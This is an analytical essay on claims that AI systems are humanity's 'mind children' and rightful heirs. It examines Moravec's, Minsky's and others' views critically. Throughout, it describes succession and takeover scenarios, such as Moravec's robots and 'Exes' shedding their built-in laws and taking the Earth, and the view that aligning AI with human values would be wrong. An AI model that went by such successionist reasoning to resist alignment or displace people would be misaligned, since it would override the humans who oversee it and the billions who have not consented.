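# Claims that AI systems are humanity's mind children and rightful heirs

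## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Some AI researchers, technology executives and futurists describe advanced AI systems as humanity's children or heirs, and say that a future belonging to such systems would still be humanity's future. The idea's best-known name comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which presents intelligent machines as offspring of human minds rather than human bodies. By September 2025 the idea had enough supporters for an invitation-only symposium in New York on AI that would deserve to replace humanity.

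Succession means the transfer of power and resources from humans to AI, whether or not humans survive. AI successionism is the view that succession would be good or right, not merely likely. Many successionists appeal to what can be called the lineage argument.

### The lineage argument

In its barest form the argument runs:

1. Humans make AI, and make it out of human knowledge, so AI descends from humanity.
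2. The future of humanity's descendants counts as humanity's own future.
3. So AI's future counts as humanity's future, even if no humans remain.

The conclusion follows only if descent means the same thing in both premises. If it just means that humans caused AI to exist, the first premise is easy to grant, but perhaps too weak to support the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AIs are literally our descendants, concedes in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that if you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles along, those pebbles are technically your descendants too. Yet nobody thinks of the pebbles' future as their own.

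The premise about descendants' futures gets its appeal from the case of children and grandchildren, whom we help bring into existence but are also connected to by resemblance, upbringing and love. It's unclear which of these connections makes their futures matter to us. One answer comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, whom Nick Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Adams describes the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects": a more just society, science and philosophy, particular artistic and cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. If that is why distant generations matter to us, an AI's future is ours to the extent that the AI carries on those projects, whereas the lineage argument's conclusion is all-or-nothing. An AI that went on doing physics would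 carry on one of the projects, but the hope about grandchildren would end with the last humans.

"Counts as" is also ambiguous. It might only classify, since a historian in the far future could reasonably place the deeds of AIs in the same long history as Rome and the steam engine. Or it might evaluate, so that people alive now have reason to care about AI's future as they care about their own, and perhaps to accept being replaced. Only the evaluative sense would console anyone. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a passage that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, reports a common intuition that "we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do". But Christiano adds that people who feel this also agree that it would be a problem to turn the universe over to an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. Since humans would have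 made that AI too, people who agree have given up the idea that being made by humans is enough to count in the evaluative sense.

### Will it happen, may we, should we, and would it still be us?

People often make four claims about succession together: that it will happen, that it is permissible, that it would be good, and that it would continue humanity. Each can be true while the others are false.

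The prediction is the easiest part of the claim to separate from the rest. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected humanity to end up permanently under the rule of a (hopefully benevolent) AI. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he preferred it to everyone dying. Other people blur prediction and endorsement. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, explains the Silicon Valley coinage "handoverism" as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. The speed of AI progress or competition between labs might be evidence for "will", but neither bears on "should". People don't usually blame anyone for what nobody could have stopped, so inevitability can serve as an excuse, but it's a weak one for someone who is building the AI.

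Someone can also think succession is good without thinking it continues humanity. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published an essay in 2026 defending a handoff to AIs that pursue what is objectively good, even if the result is alien to present human values. Part of its case is that the default future is likely to be far from the best available, and a handoff only has to beat that default. The essay also points out that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, and suggests a deal in which current values govern the nearby region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The argument doesn't depend on AIs being our children, so if it works, it would work equally well for benevolent machines from another star.

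The reverse combination is also possible, as when a dynasty continues through an heir its founders would have loathed. If AIs are our descendants and build something horrible, it will continue our history, but that won't make it any better.

Permissibility is about what some people may do to others, so a good outcome doesn't settle it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the harshest critics of Silicon Valley futurism, writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that of roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion do not want superintelligence or any other digital successor taking over. The figure is rhetorical, not a polling result, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If a large majority of living people refuse, a successionist who is right about how wonderful the AI future would be still has to explain what entitles a few companies to bring it about. If everyone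 agreed, succession could be permissible and still be a terrible mistake.

Successionists combine these claims, as a definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel shows. In the Vox passage that Torres (2026) quotes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Samuel describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution". They think AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it's therefore wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. "Next step" sounds like a forecast, "superiors" is a value judgement, and "rightful heir" implies both continuity and entitlement.

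### Four senses of "heir"

The word "heir" needs the same treatment, because it can mean any of these:

- something that exists because of us;
- something that resembles us, by having our knowledge, habits or values;
- something with moral status, meaning that it has interests others are obliged to take into account;
- something entitled to what we have.

AI is most plainly our heir in the sense that humans caused it to exist, but this sense carries the least weight. Resemblance can be partial, since a machine might inherit every fact humans have written down but none of their concern for one another. Hanson doesn't rely on causation alone. He says the descendants most worth indulging include those that inherit more of our features.

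Moral status neither requires human origin nor follows from it. An intelligent extraterrestrial who could suffer would have it, and a chess program written by a human probably doesn't. Resemblance to us doesn't guarantee it either. The philosophical commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* considers successors who share our beliefs, desires and memories but have no subjective experience. It grants that the idea is coherent on some (disputed) theories of mind, then compares such an existence to endless sleepwalking, in which one might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or play the piano brilliantly without ever being aware of it. Few people would choose extra years like that for themselves. It's hard to see why a whole civilisation living that way would be worth much more, unless, as some philosophers think, knowledge and achievement have value even when nobody experiences them.

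"Rightful heir" suggests entitlement, which nothing earlier in the list establishes. A being with moral status has a claim to decent treatment, but that is far less than a claim to the whole estate. Adult children have moral status, resemble their parents and owe their existence to them, but they still may not take their parents' house while their parents are living in it. An heir ordinarily receives property after the owner dies. Before that, a transfer is a gift, and the owner has to agree to it. Succession while billions of people are alive looks much more like a gift than an inheritance. Entitlement doesn't depend on descent either, since owners can leave their property to strangers.

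### Transformed humans and newly built AI

The heir discussed so far is an AI built from scratch. Many people who want a future beyond *Homo sapiens* are instead thinking of humans who radically enhance themselves or copy their minds into computers (usually called uploading).

Torres's October 2026 article on the term "AI successionism" discusses this split. It criticizes the cluster of ideologies that Torres labels with the acronym TESCREAL and considers the dominant Silicon Valley worldview. According to Torres, most TESCREAL adherents want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, but as extensions of us. They hope for a superintelligence that does what its makers want and lets them merge with it. AI successionists would instead build autonomous superintelligences from scratch that displace humans, which Torres compares to releasing an invasive species on an island. Torres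 expects the two camps to quarrel increasingly in public.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described two options in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", which Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes. Humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman wanted to avoid the first outcome. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and many readers thought he was welcoming replacement.

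The investor Peter Thiel belongs on the transformation side. When an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, he hesitated at length before saying yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares this with the programme of the twentieth-century eugenicists.

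Torres opposes both camps and calls both "pro-extinctionist". The charge against the transformers needs a further argument, because some of them hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, on which posthumans arrive and ordinary humans live on alongside them. Torres finds this implausible because humans would be obsolete and would use up resources that posthumans could put to "better" purposes, and so wouldn't last long. Competition is a serious worry, but the argument that coexistence must fail assumes that posthumans would keep humans around only if humans were useful to them. Whether posthumans would care about humans for their own sake is the point in dispute. Torres also reads more into some people than they have said. Altman's list of possible merges runs from uploading, which he said he'd love, to becoming close friends with a chatbot, which wouldn't end the species. Torres allows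 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of both the promise and the risks of uploading, would probably never publicly say that our species should die out.

The distinction between uploaded people and newly built AI matters a great deal for the lineage argument. Suppose uploading works and preserves psychological continuity, a strong enough chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. On one well-known theory of personal identity, the uploaded person is then the same person as before. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* calls this kind of transition a "benign" form of human extinction, because the species disappears but the individuals survive. Uploads wouldn't need the lineage argument, since people have a claim on their own future without being anyone's heir. Nobody survives in this way through newly built AI, so the case for it as humanity's heir rests entirely on descent.

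Some cases fall between uploads and AI built from scratch, such as a person who replaces one faculty after another with software, or an upload that someone copies and edits a thousand times. But the clear cases are very different, and support for uploading doesn't transfer to AI built from scratch.

### What would count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, the permanent loss of the long-term potential of humanity or its successors. Whether a world of AI alone would be one depends on who counts as "humanity", and the answer differs between the two best-known definitions.

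Bostrom, who introduced the concept, first defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) in terms of annihilating "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtailing its potential. His 2013 paper defines it more carefully, requiring that the extinction be "premature" and that the potential be a "potential for desirable future development". He avoids mentioning *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason to suppose that the biological species matches what we have reason to value. If humans changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that might be no loss, and permanently preventing every such change might itself be a catastrophe. In his *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), he extends this reasoning to AI. If humans merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it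 might be if the new life forms had a far worse quality of life.

So an AI-only world meets the survival condition in Bostrom's definition almost automatically, and the verdict depends on whether its future is "desirable". In one of his examples, machines without conscious experience replace biological intelligence, and the future is rich and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited". Even though the machines descend from humans, he classifies this as flawed realization, his term for a future that reaches advanced technology but permanently achieves only a small part of its possible value.

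Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and that if we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them. An AI-only world could therefore still be humanity's future in Ord's sense, provided that the AIs came from us and can consider what is right and act on it. If they are only very good at reaching whatever goals they happen to have, humanity has ended and its potential has been destroyed.

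| | Bostrom | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to "humanity" | Intelligent life that originated on Earth | Humans, and any new moral agents we give rise to |
| AI alone, conscious and flourishing, indifferent to morality | Humanity survives; the verdict depends on how much value is lost | Humanity is gone: a catastrophe |
| AI alone, morally reflective, no experience | Humanity survives, but probably a flawed realization | Humanity survives; the value of its future is a separate matter |

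The entries for AI alone are inferences from the two definitions, since neither philosopher addresses these exact cases in the quoted passages. But they show that the philosophers set different requirements. Moral agency is the ability to act for moral reasons, and moral status is having interests that matter. An AI might have either one without the other.

Descent plays a small role in the definition. Taken literally, "Earth-originating" would include an intelligent species that evolved long after humans had died out. Bostrom has said elsewhere that such a species would not strictly be part of the future of humanity, and Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its 'descendants'" for that reason. The group considered dropping lineage and defining the catastrophe as the loss of potential for value in the universe. It decided against this partly because human extinction might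 then not count as a catastrophe if an unrelated species could make good use of our part of space. Lineage helps settle whose potential is at stake, but not how good the resulting future would be. *Beyond Humans* instead proposes extending the definition to all sentient life, so the lost future of animals would presumably count against an AI-only world too.

The choice has practical consequences because Bostrom builds a rule of thumb on his definition. The rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who follows it and accepts that flourishing AIs are humanity would have to count a world of such AIs, with no humans, as an OK outcome. Bostrom's lower bound for biological human life in the reachable universe is 10³⁴ life-years, against 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years if minds run mainly on computers.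 The larger figure would be a further reason to favour a world of AIs, but it counts emulations of human brains, so applying it to newly built AIs requires the further assumption that their lives would be worth as much as those of emulated humans.

The same accounting can also make restraint look disastrous. Bostrom holds that if humanity survives but never gets close to the technological maximum, it has stagnated permanently, which is a kind of existential catastrophe. Torres concludes that, on this view, never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. Strictly, Bostrom requires only the capability, but his list of what a mature civilisation could do includes making entirely artificial superintelligent minds.

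The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, noted in a report on these definitions that it's sometimes better to talk about extinction risk, because everyone understands the phrase. That is good advice for discussing succession. People can disagree about whether a world of AI alone would contain humanity's future, but it would contain no humans, and a definition that counts it as survival can make that easy to miss.

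## Moravec and Minsky: robots as the children of human minds

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, rested his case for robots as offspring on a theory of inheritance. In *Mind Children* he treats a human being as the product of two stocks of information. Genes hold one of them. The other is culture, which people learn from each other and keep outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. From there Moravec argues roughly as follows:

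1. Our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through genes. Humans also inherit through culture, and rely on it more and more.
2. Culture changes far faster than genes do, and inventions from movable type onwards have sped it up further.
3. Culture still depends entirely on living humans, but each year machines, which are themselves a product of culture, do more of the work of maintaining and extending it.
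4. Sooner or later machines will know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
5. Culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and will no longer need human biology.

He calls this last stage a "new genetic takeover", in which one carrier of inheritance replaces another, and says human DNA "will find itself out of a job". Brad Leithauser (1989), reviewing the book for *The New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, took Moravec to be asking readers to redraw the tree of life, since its main division would no longer be between plants and animals.

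Moravec's machines would inherit what people know, which makes his version of the lineage argument a good deal stronger than one that relies only on people having caused the machines to exist. He also gives a reason to care about this inheritance, which is that people's genes usually survive in their relatives when they die, but much of what they worked to learn disappears. A grandchild carries about a quarter of your genes and may never hear of your ideas. If you identify with your mind more than your body, as Moravec plainly does, a machine that carried on your thinking might be a closer relation than the grandchild.

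But Moravec goes from the survival of culture to the survival of *us* without defending the step. A culture that can do without humans needn't get rid of them, so he has to add a competition that DNA loses. He describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". "Usurped" is a strange word for what an heir does, since a usurper takes the throne without being entitled to it.

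It's also unclear how much of human culture makes sense without humans. Culture developed among animals that get hungry, fall in love and dread dying. Those traits come largely from genes, and they are why lullabies and funerals exist. Machines could store every lullaby without having any use for them. Without humans, little would tie the culture to human needs, and the machines' values could change greatly without anyone choosing the result.

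### Four generations of robots

In the 1970s, Moravec guessed that human-level machines would arrive in the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he decided they would take another twenty years. He told Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, that he then got serious and plotted a hundred data points on the past growth of computers. From these he estimated a date of about 2040.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, divided the decades before that date into four generations of "universal robots". A universal robot would run many programs on one body, as a personal computer does, so its owner could install programs for cooking or car repair. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The last column of the table gives the higher figures from Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec's update of his 1999 article.

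| Generation | Dates forecast in 1994 | Computing power, 1994 | Animal comparison, 1994 | New ability | Computing power, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement | 20,000 MIPS |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment | 100,000 MIPS |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate | Simulating the world before acting | 5,000,000 MIPS |
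| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS | Human | Reasoning | 100,000,000 MIPS (whole human brain) |

Moravec bases his figure for the brain on the retina, whose wiring scientists understand unusually well. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million tiny regions of an image, some ten times a second. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, and multiplying gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounds up to 100 million. The method assumes that the brain computes at about the same rate per gram as the retina's circuitry.

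Moravec wrote that a first-generation robot would have "the personality of a washing machine". The second generation would have "conditioning modules", separate programs that, for example, reward a robot for finishing a job quickly and punish it for hitting something. The third would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it, and could learn by watching someone else. The fourth could hear that the bath was running, work out that it would overflow and go to turn off the tap. It could also turn an instruction like "make a smarter robot" into a plan, which would allow the takeover in *Mind Children* to begin.

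Moravec says that the conditioning modules define a robot's likes and dislikes, so these machines would get their knowledge from human culture but their wants from whoever wrote the modules. He told Platt that the robots' goals and methods would be imitations of ours. This may be true if their makers want it to be, but nothing in the theory of cultural inheritance guarantees it.

As of 2026, Moravec's forecast has the order of events wrong. He put reasoning last, but AI systems without bodies already hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, while the first-generation robot is about sixteen years overdue. Robot vacuum cleaners are common, and mobile robots work in many warehouses, but no company sells a machine that a household can trust with almost any chore. In the 2008 article, he admitted that commercial mobile robots had found few jobs. Only about 10,000 were at work worldwide,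 and their makers were struggling or defunct. Customers sent back robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

Moravec had explained why this might happen. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand for abstract thought, so thought should be easier to mechanise. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He expected conventional AI programs to be superhuman reasoners by the 2030s, but he thought they would need a robot's model of the physical world to reason about. AI trained on human text got a long way without one, and it inherited more directly from human culture than the machines he imagined.

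A single data-centre AI chip now performs well over 100 trillion simple operations a second. Moravec put the whole brain at about 100 trillion instructions a second, although operations and instructions aren't quite the same thing. In 2008 he proposed a test of his view that enough computing power would eventually bring human abilities. If he was wrong, robots would still lack some skills when their computers matched a brain. Reliable housework currently looks like one of those skills, but a shortage of data for training robot hands would also explain that, without anything special about brains.

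### The long retirement

Moravec expected that if robots did all the work, most people would have no wages, and the robots would buy nothing. Money would pile up in the automated industries while everyone else ran out of it until, in the extreme case, warehouses were full of goods that nobody could buy. His remedy for the United States was to expand Social Security, the state pension system. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions and lower the retirement age "towards birth". He told Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that despite his free-market reflexes he saw no alternative to redistribution, because even the best human workers would be unable to compete with the machines. He described the result as the comfortable retirement of "the original-model human race".

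Moravec forecast that by around 2050, fully automated corporations would compete for choosy human customers, whose spending would be the corporations' main income. The corporations could own property and make contracts, but a competitor or a court could destroy them. Robots would not vote, so the vote would be one of the few advantages humans kept, and their main job as voters would be to protect their pensions. Moravec expected "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, but engineers can build a robot that enjoys the role, as evolution did with worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers.

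Making robots that enjoy servitude fits poorly with the family metaphor, because parents don't usually raise their children to enjoy it. If the robots have moral status, humanity seems to be treating its children badly. Moravec would answer that a being who loves its work isn't wronged by having to do it, but that is at least debatable when the employer designed it to love the work. If the robots have no moral status, the bondage is harmless, but it's hard to see why anyone should be glad that they will outlive us.

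To keep the arrangement stable, Moravec wanted lawmakers to build an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's "Laws of Robotics" into every corporation's character, including human rights and antitrust law. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against rogue ones. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to repair the failures of the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how well people designed the machines and the laws, and called that the most important thing humanity would ever do.

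### The Exes

Some humans wouldn't want to retire. Moravec thought it would become possible to replace every part of a person's body and brain while preserving the person, and he worried that transformed people of unlimited power might trample the planet. His compromise allows people on Earth to improve their biology within broad human bounds. Anyone who wants more becomes an "ex-human" and gives up legal standing as a human, including police protection, income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In exchange they get complete freedom and a severance payment large enough for a homestead in space.

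The other kind of "Ex" starts as a company. High taxes on large and dangerous facilities on Earth push corporate research into the asteroids, and when a parent firm fails, its research division keeps operating without it. The division rarely encounters situations that trigger its built-in laws, and those laws weaken as it alters itself without human voters to direct the changes. Platt quotes Moravec calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

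In Moravec's scenario, Exes of both kinds continually redesign themselves and swap design tips until their different origins become hard to see. They trade, merge, split and pick up parasites. Moravec compared them to the life in pond water under a microscope, but with creatures up to the size of planets. If an entity falls behind, its neighbours are likely to eat it and use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. He expected this to happen routinely to humans who wait too long to leave Earth, though a few might negotiate good terms for their absorption, like graduates meeting recruiters or "Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

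Moravec proposes that an Ex would stay recognisably itself by keeping a "constitution", a small set of general principles that it rarely alters and deliberately doesn't question, while it rewrites everything else as often as it likes. Constitutions occasionally change, by accident or after long study, and one Ex may copy part of another's. Those that work well spread, and some die out. Through this Darwinian process, constitutions would become "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world".

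Moravec was hopeful about what they would contain. Ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law, and ex-humans would stay decent, since he saw no reason why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. His better argument was that a human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but a superintelligence would remember its dealings with billions, so cheats among these immortals would soon find nobody willing to deal with them.

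That is a good reason to expect honest trade, but a much weaker reason to expect kindness. Suppose an Ex's constitution has a clause protecting the old humans on Earth. The clause uses resources and attracts no useful trading partners, because the humans have little to offer. Exes with the clause grow a bit more slowly than neighbours without it, and slow growth is dangerous in this ecology. Protecting the helpless might make up for this by showing that an Ex is trustworthy, but that is a hope about how superintelligences would bargain, and Moravec doesn't argue for it.

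Selection would keep traits that help any competitor, such as caution, reliability in deals and curiosity about how things work. Some of these would have come from us, but an alien civilisation that went through the same process would probably end up with much the same traits, so human origins would explain little about what the Exes were like. Moravec compares their self-redesign to the arch, which passed from stone bridges to iron ones, and to a clever radio circuit that outlived the vacuum tubes engineers first built it from. Both designs survived because they stayed useful. Robert Adams holds that distant generations matter to us because they carry on our projects. Of those projects, the Exes might well carry on science, and perhaps very little else.

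Moravec describes one more way humans might survive. Competition in the crowded inner solar system would favour thought over physical strength, so the Exes there would turn nearly all their matter into computers, and the region would become what he calls a cyberspace. He told Blair that it would be hard to draw boundaries there between an individual and a community. In a passage from his unpublished manuscript, printed with the interview, this cyberspace expands outwards, swallowing worlds and recreating them inside itself without their inhabitants noticing. Humans would live on as "living memories" in the minds of powerful patrons. This will console someone who thinks a perfect simulation of a person is that person, but the heirs would be keeping humans without giving them any part in governing.

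### "A continuation of us"

Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth and that humanity wouldn't last long, although the takeover would be "swift and painless". When Platt described this as our demise, Moravec disagreed. "The robots will be a continuation of us," he said, and they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation.

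But parents die of age or illness whether or not they have children, whereas in Moravec's scenario humans last only until their descendants want the planet. Each human generation also replaces its parents with more humans, who go on to have children of their own, while this succession would happen once and leave no human parents behind. The comparison is right that everyone alive will be replaced by someone and that most people are at peace with this. It leaves open whether they are at peace because the replacements descend from them or because they raised and love the people who will replace them.

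Moravec added that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect us. He suggested that superintelligent machines could trace atomic events backwards in time and rebuild everyone who had ever lived. He seems to have meant this as a serious advantage of robot heirs.

Platt also asked about people who wanted no part of it. Moravec first said that they would get used to it, and then that the free market would give them a choice. People would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious and has their best interests at heart. Each purchase might be voluntary, but buying a housecleaning robot doesn't mean agreeing to the end of the species, and no buyer gets to vote on that outcome. Moravec also argued that nobody could control what happened, and called people like himself "mosquitoes pushing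 at a rolling boulder". In *Mind Children*, however, he borrows Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and says that humans, with their partial sight, can choose to guide its hand.

Some of his enthusiasm was unrelated to lineage. He asked Platt, "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" and said that we had surely played out most of the interesting scenarios already. That is a judgement about which future would be more worthwhile, and it applies as much to interesting aliens as to interesting descendants.

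Moravec's next book, *Robot* (1998), kept the metaphor and made it more demanding. He now expected machines to reach human level by 2040 and surpass us by 2050. He wrote that we can think of intelligent machines as "children of our minds" because they will grow out of us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. But a machine could grow out of us without sharing our skills or values. The publisher's synopsis, which Blackwell's reproduces, nevertheless describes robots supplanting us as our "evolutionary heirs" and claims that we will want them to outdistance us because they are our children. If shared values are part of what makes them our children, that is a reason to want this only once we know they share our values, and only for as long as their descendants do too.

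The future in *Robot* also includes people who upload their minds. Robert Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe how these people and AIs both belong to the "Mind Fire", a posthuman society that spreads across the universe. They see in it the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a despised body, a glorious new world, and a period of paradise on Earth (here, the pensions) before the final overthrow. The resemblance may help explain why the story appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. The mix of AIs and uploaded people matters more for the lineage argument, because the uploaded people have a claim to be us that the AIs lack.

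A 1999 Los Angeles Times column, *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, raised other complaints. It noted that believers in thinking machines dismissed people's revulsion at such claims as "species chauvinism", which philosophers call speciesism. It also quoted Rob Kling, who had organised a symposium on the subject. Kling asked whether superintelligent machines grow, spring up or get built by companies, and pointed out that industry wanted robot arms for specific jobs and had very little demand for general intelligence. That was reasonable in 1999, but companies now spend enormous sums on general-purpose AI, so his forecast has proved less accurate than Moravec's. His question about who builds the machines is still a good one, because words like "evolution" and "progress" make it easy to forget that particular people decide to build them.

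### Minsky's change of subject

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up Moravec's phrase in *Scientific American* in October 1994. His essay, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), begins with the complaint that human lives are too short. Minsky argues that medicine has raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which stays near 115 years, and that bodies wear out in too many ways for biology to repair them all. He concludes that people will replace the parts, since hearts are pumps and digestive systems are chemical reactors.

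Brains are harder to replace. Minsky wrote that you can't swap your brain for someone else's and stay the same person, because you would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity", a claim that later caused problems for him. He said a replacement would have to copy enough of what each part of your brain does, and he thought that nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would make this possible.

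Minsky also thought that it would be worth doing, because human brains learn so slowly. He cites Thomas Landauer, who reviewed many experiments and found that people never took in and later remembered more than about two bits per second for any extended time. At that rate, learning for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would add up to roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. By the end of this part of the essay, humans have replaced every part of themselves and are "making ourselves into machines".

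Minsky asks whether machines will replace us, and says that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He prefers Moravec's suggestion that we regard future intelligent machines as our mind children. He later writes that we'll be able to construct replacement bodies and brains that work far faster than biology. "Hence," he says, we could design our mind children to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute would seem to them as long as a year. This moves from replacement brains for us to the minds of other beings. Later he asks what our mind children should know, how many we should produce and who should decide their attributes, which are questions about making new people.

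Minsky drops the distinction between "us" and "them" for people who turn themselves into machines, then does the same for machines that were never people. His own account of identity counts against this step, because a mind designed from scratch keeps none of the processes that make you who you are. The desire for a longer life, which motivates the first half of his essay, is also no reason to build such machines.

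Minsky closes by answering the question in his title: "Yes, but they will be our children." He adds that we owe our minds to every creature that lived and died in "the struggle called Evolution", and that our job is to keep their work from ending in "meaningless waste".

The appeal has force. Billions of years of struggle went into human minds, and it would be dreadful if nothing came of it. But it's hard to turn this into an obligation that robots could meet. The creatures are dead, most of them never cared about the distant future, and evolution has no purposes. If there is an obligation, humans could also meet it by flourishing for another billion years, or by changing themselves as the first half of the essay recommends. It would be owed to every ancestor, the fish as much as the apes, so it gives no special reason to favour heirs that humans made over any other intelligent species that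 might evolve on Earth. And if machines with no inner life, or with pointless goals, took over the planet, the struggle would have been wasted whoever built them.

Elsewhere in the essay, Minsky says that traditional ethics values only individuals, when it should also consider larger beings such as cultures and sciences. Moravec's argument needed this premise. If a culture matters apart from the people who live in it, then something valuable survives when the culture passes from humans to machines, and Moravec's takeover is less of a loss. Minsky asserts the premise more than he argues for it, and many people would say that cultures matter because of what they do for their members.

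Before writing the essay, Minsky tried his ideas on several groups and polled them informally. At least three quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already too long, while his scientist friends said that they could use many centuries. He found the majority's view worrying, and wondered whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous. The polls were about longer lives, but people that reluctant to extend their own lives seem unlikely to have agreed to make way for robots.

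### Penrose and Weizenbaum

The mathematician Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, in a piece called *Matter Over Mind* (1990). He complained that Moravec treated a disputed view of the mind as settled, and set out three positions on it:

1. Thinking is computation, and any sufficiently elaborate computation of the right kind is conscious, whatever hardware runs it. Penrose calls this "strong AI", and Moravec assumes it.
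2. A computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, and so control a robot as a human would, but the simulation wouldn't be conscious. Penrose attributes this to the philosopher John Searle.
3. The brain does something that no computer can even simulate. Penrose holds this view, and argued for it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

If Penrose is right, computers will never have real understanding and will remain subservient, with humans supplying society's guidance and motivation. He is objecting to Moravec's forecast, and if the objection succeeds, the question of whether thinking machines would be our children doesn't arise. Moravec replied in the 2008 article that he knew of no good evidence against the two claims he needed, that minds arise entirely from physical law and that computers can simulate physical law. By then he also conceded that there was "room for brilliant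 people to disagree", an admission that Penrose had found lacking in the book. AI systems now do much work, in mathematics and elsewhere, that most people in 1990 would have said required understanding. Penrose could answer that they do it without understanding anything, but a world full of such machines fits Searle's position much better than his own.

Searle's position is uncomfortable for successionists. If he is right, Penrose's review warns, consciousness on this planet would have surrendered to "being ruled by insentient robots". The robots would still be descended from us in the way Moravec describes, since people would have made them out of human culture, and they might have every skill we taught them. But they would have no experiences and so, on most views, no moral status. The objection is therefore compatible with the claim of descent, but it challenges the idea that descent is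 enough. Platt reports that Moravec's habitual reply was to ask how we could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it seemed conscious and said that it was. We couldn't, but we couldn't prove that it was conscious either, and the case for handing over a planet ought to rest on more than our inability to settle the question.

Penrose raised a related doubt about uploading. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation. The patient presses a button to compare each layer with its replacement, and approves the change if they feel the same. Penrose thought that someone might well not notice the loss of a small part of the brain, and that as the self shrank, less of it would be left to notice anything. The patient could approve every step while gradually losing awareness. If that is possible, Moravec's ex-humans might be newly built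 AIs with human memories, with no stronger claim to be us than any other machine.

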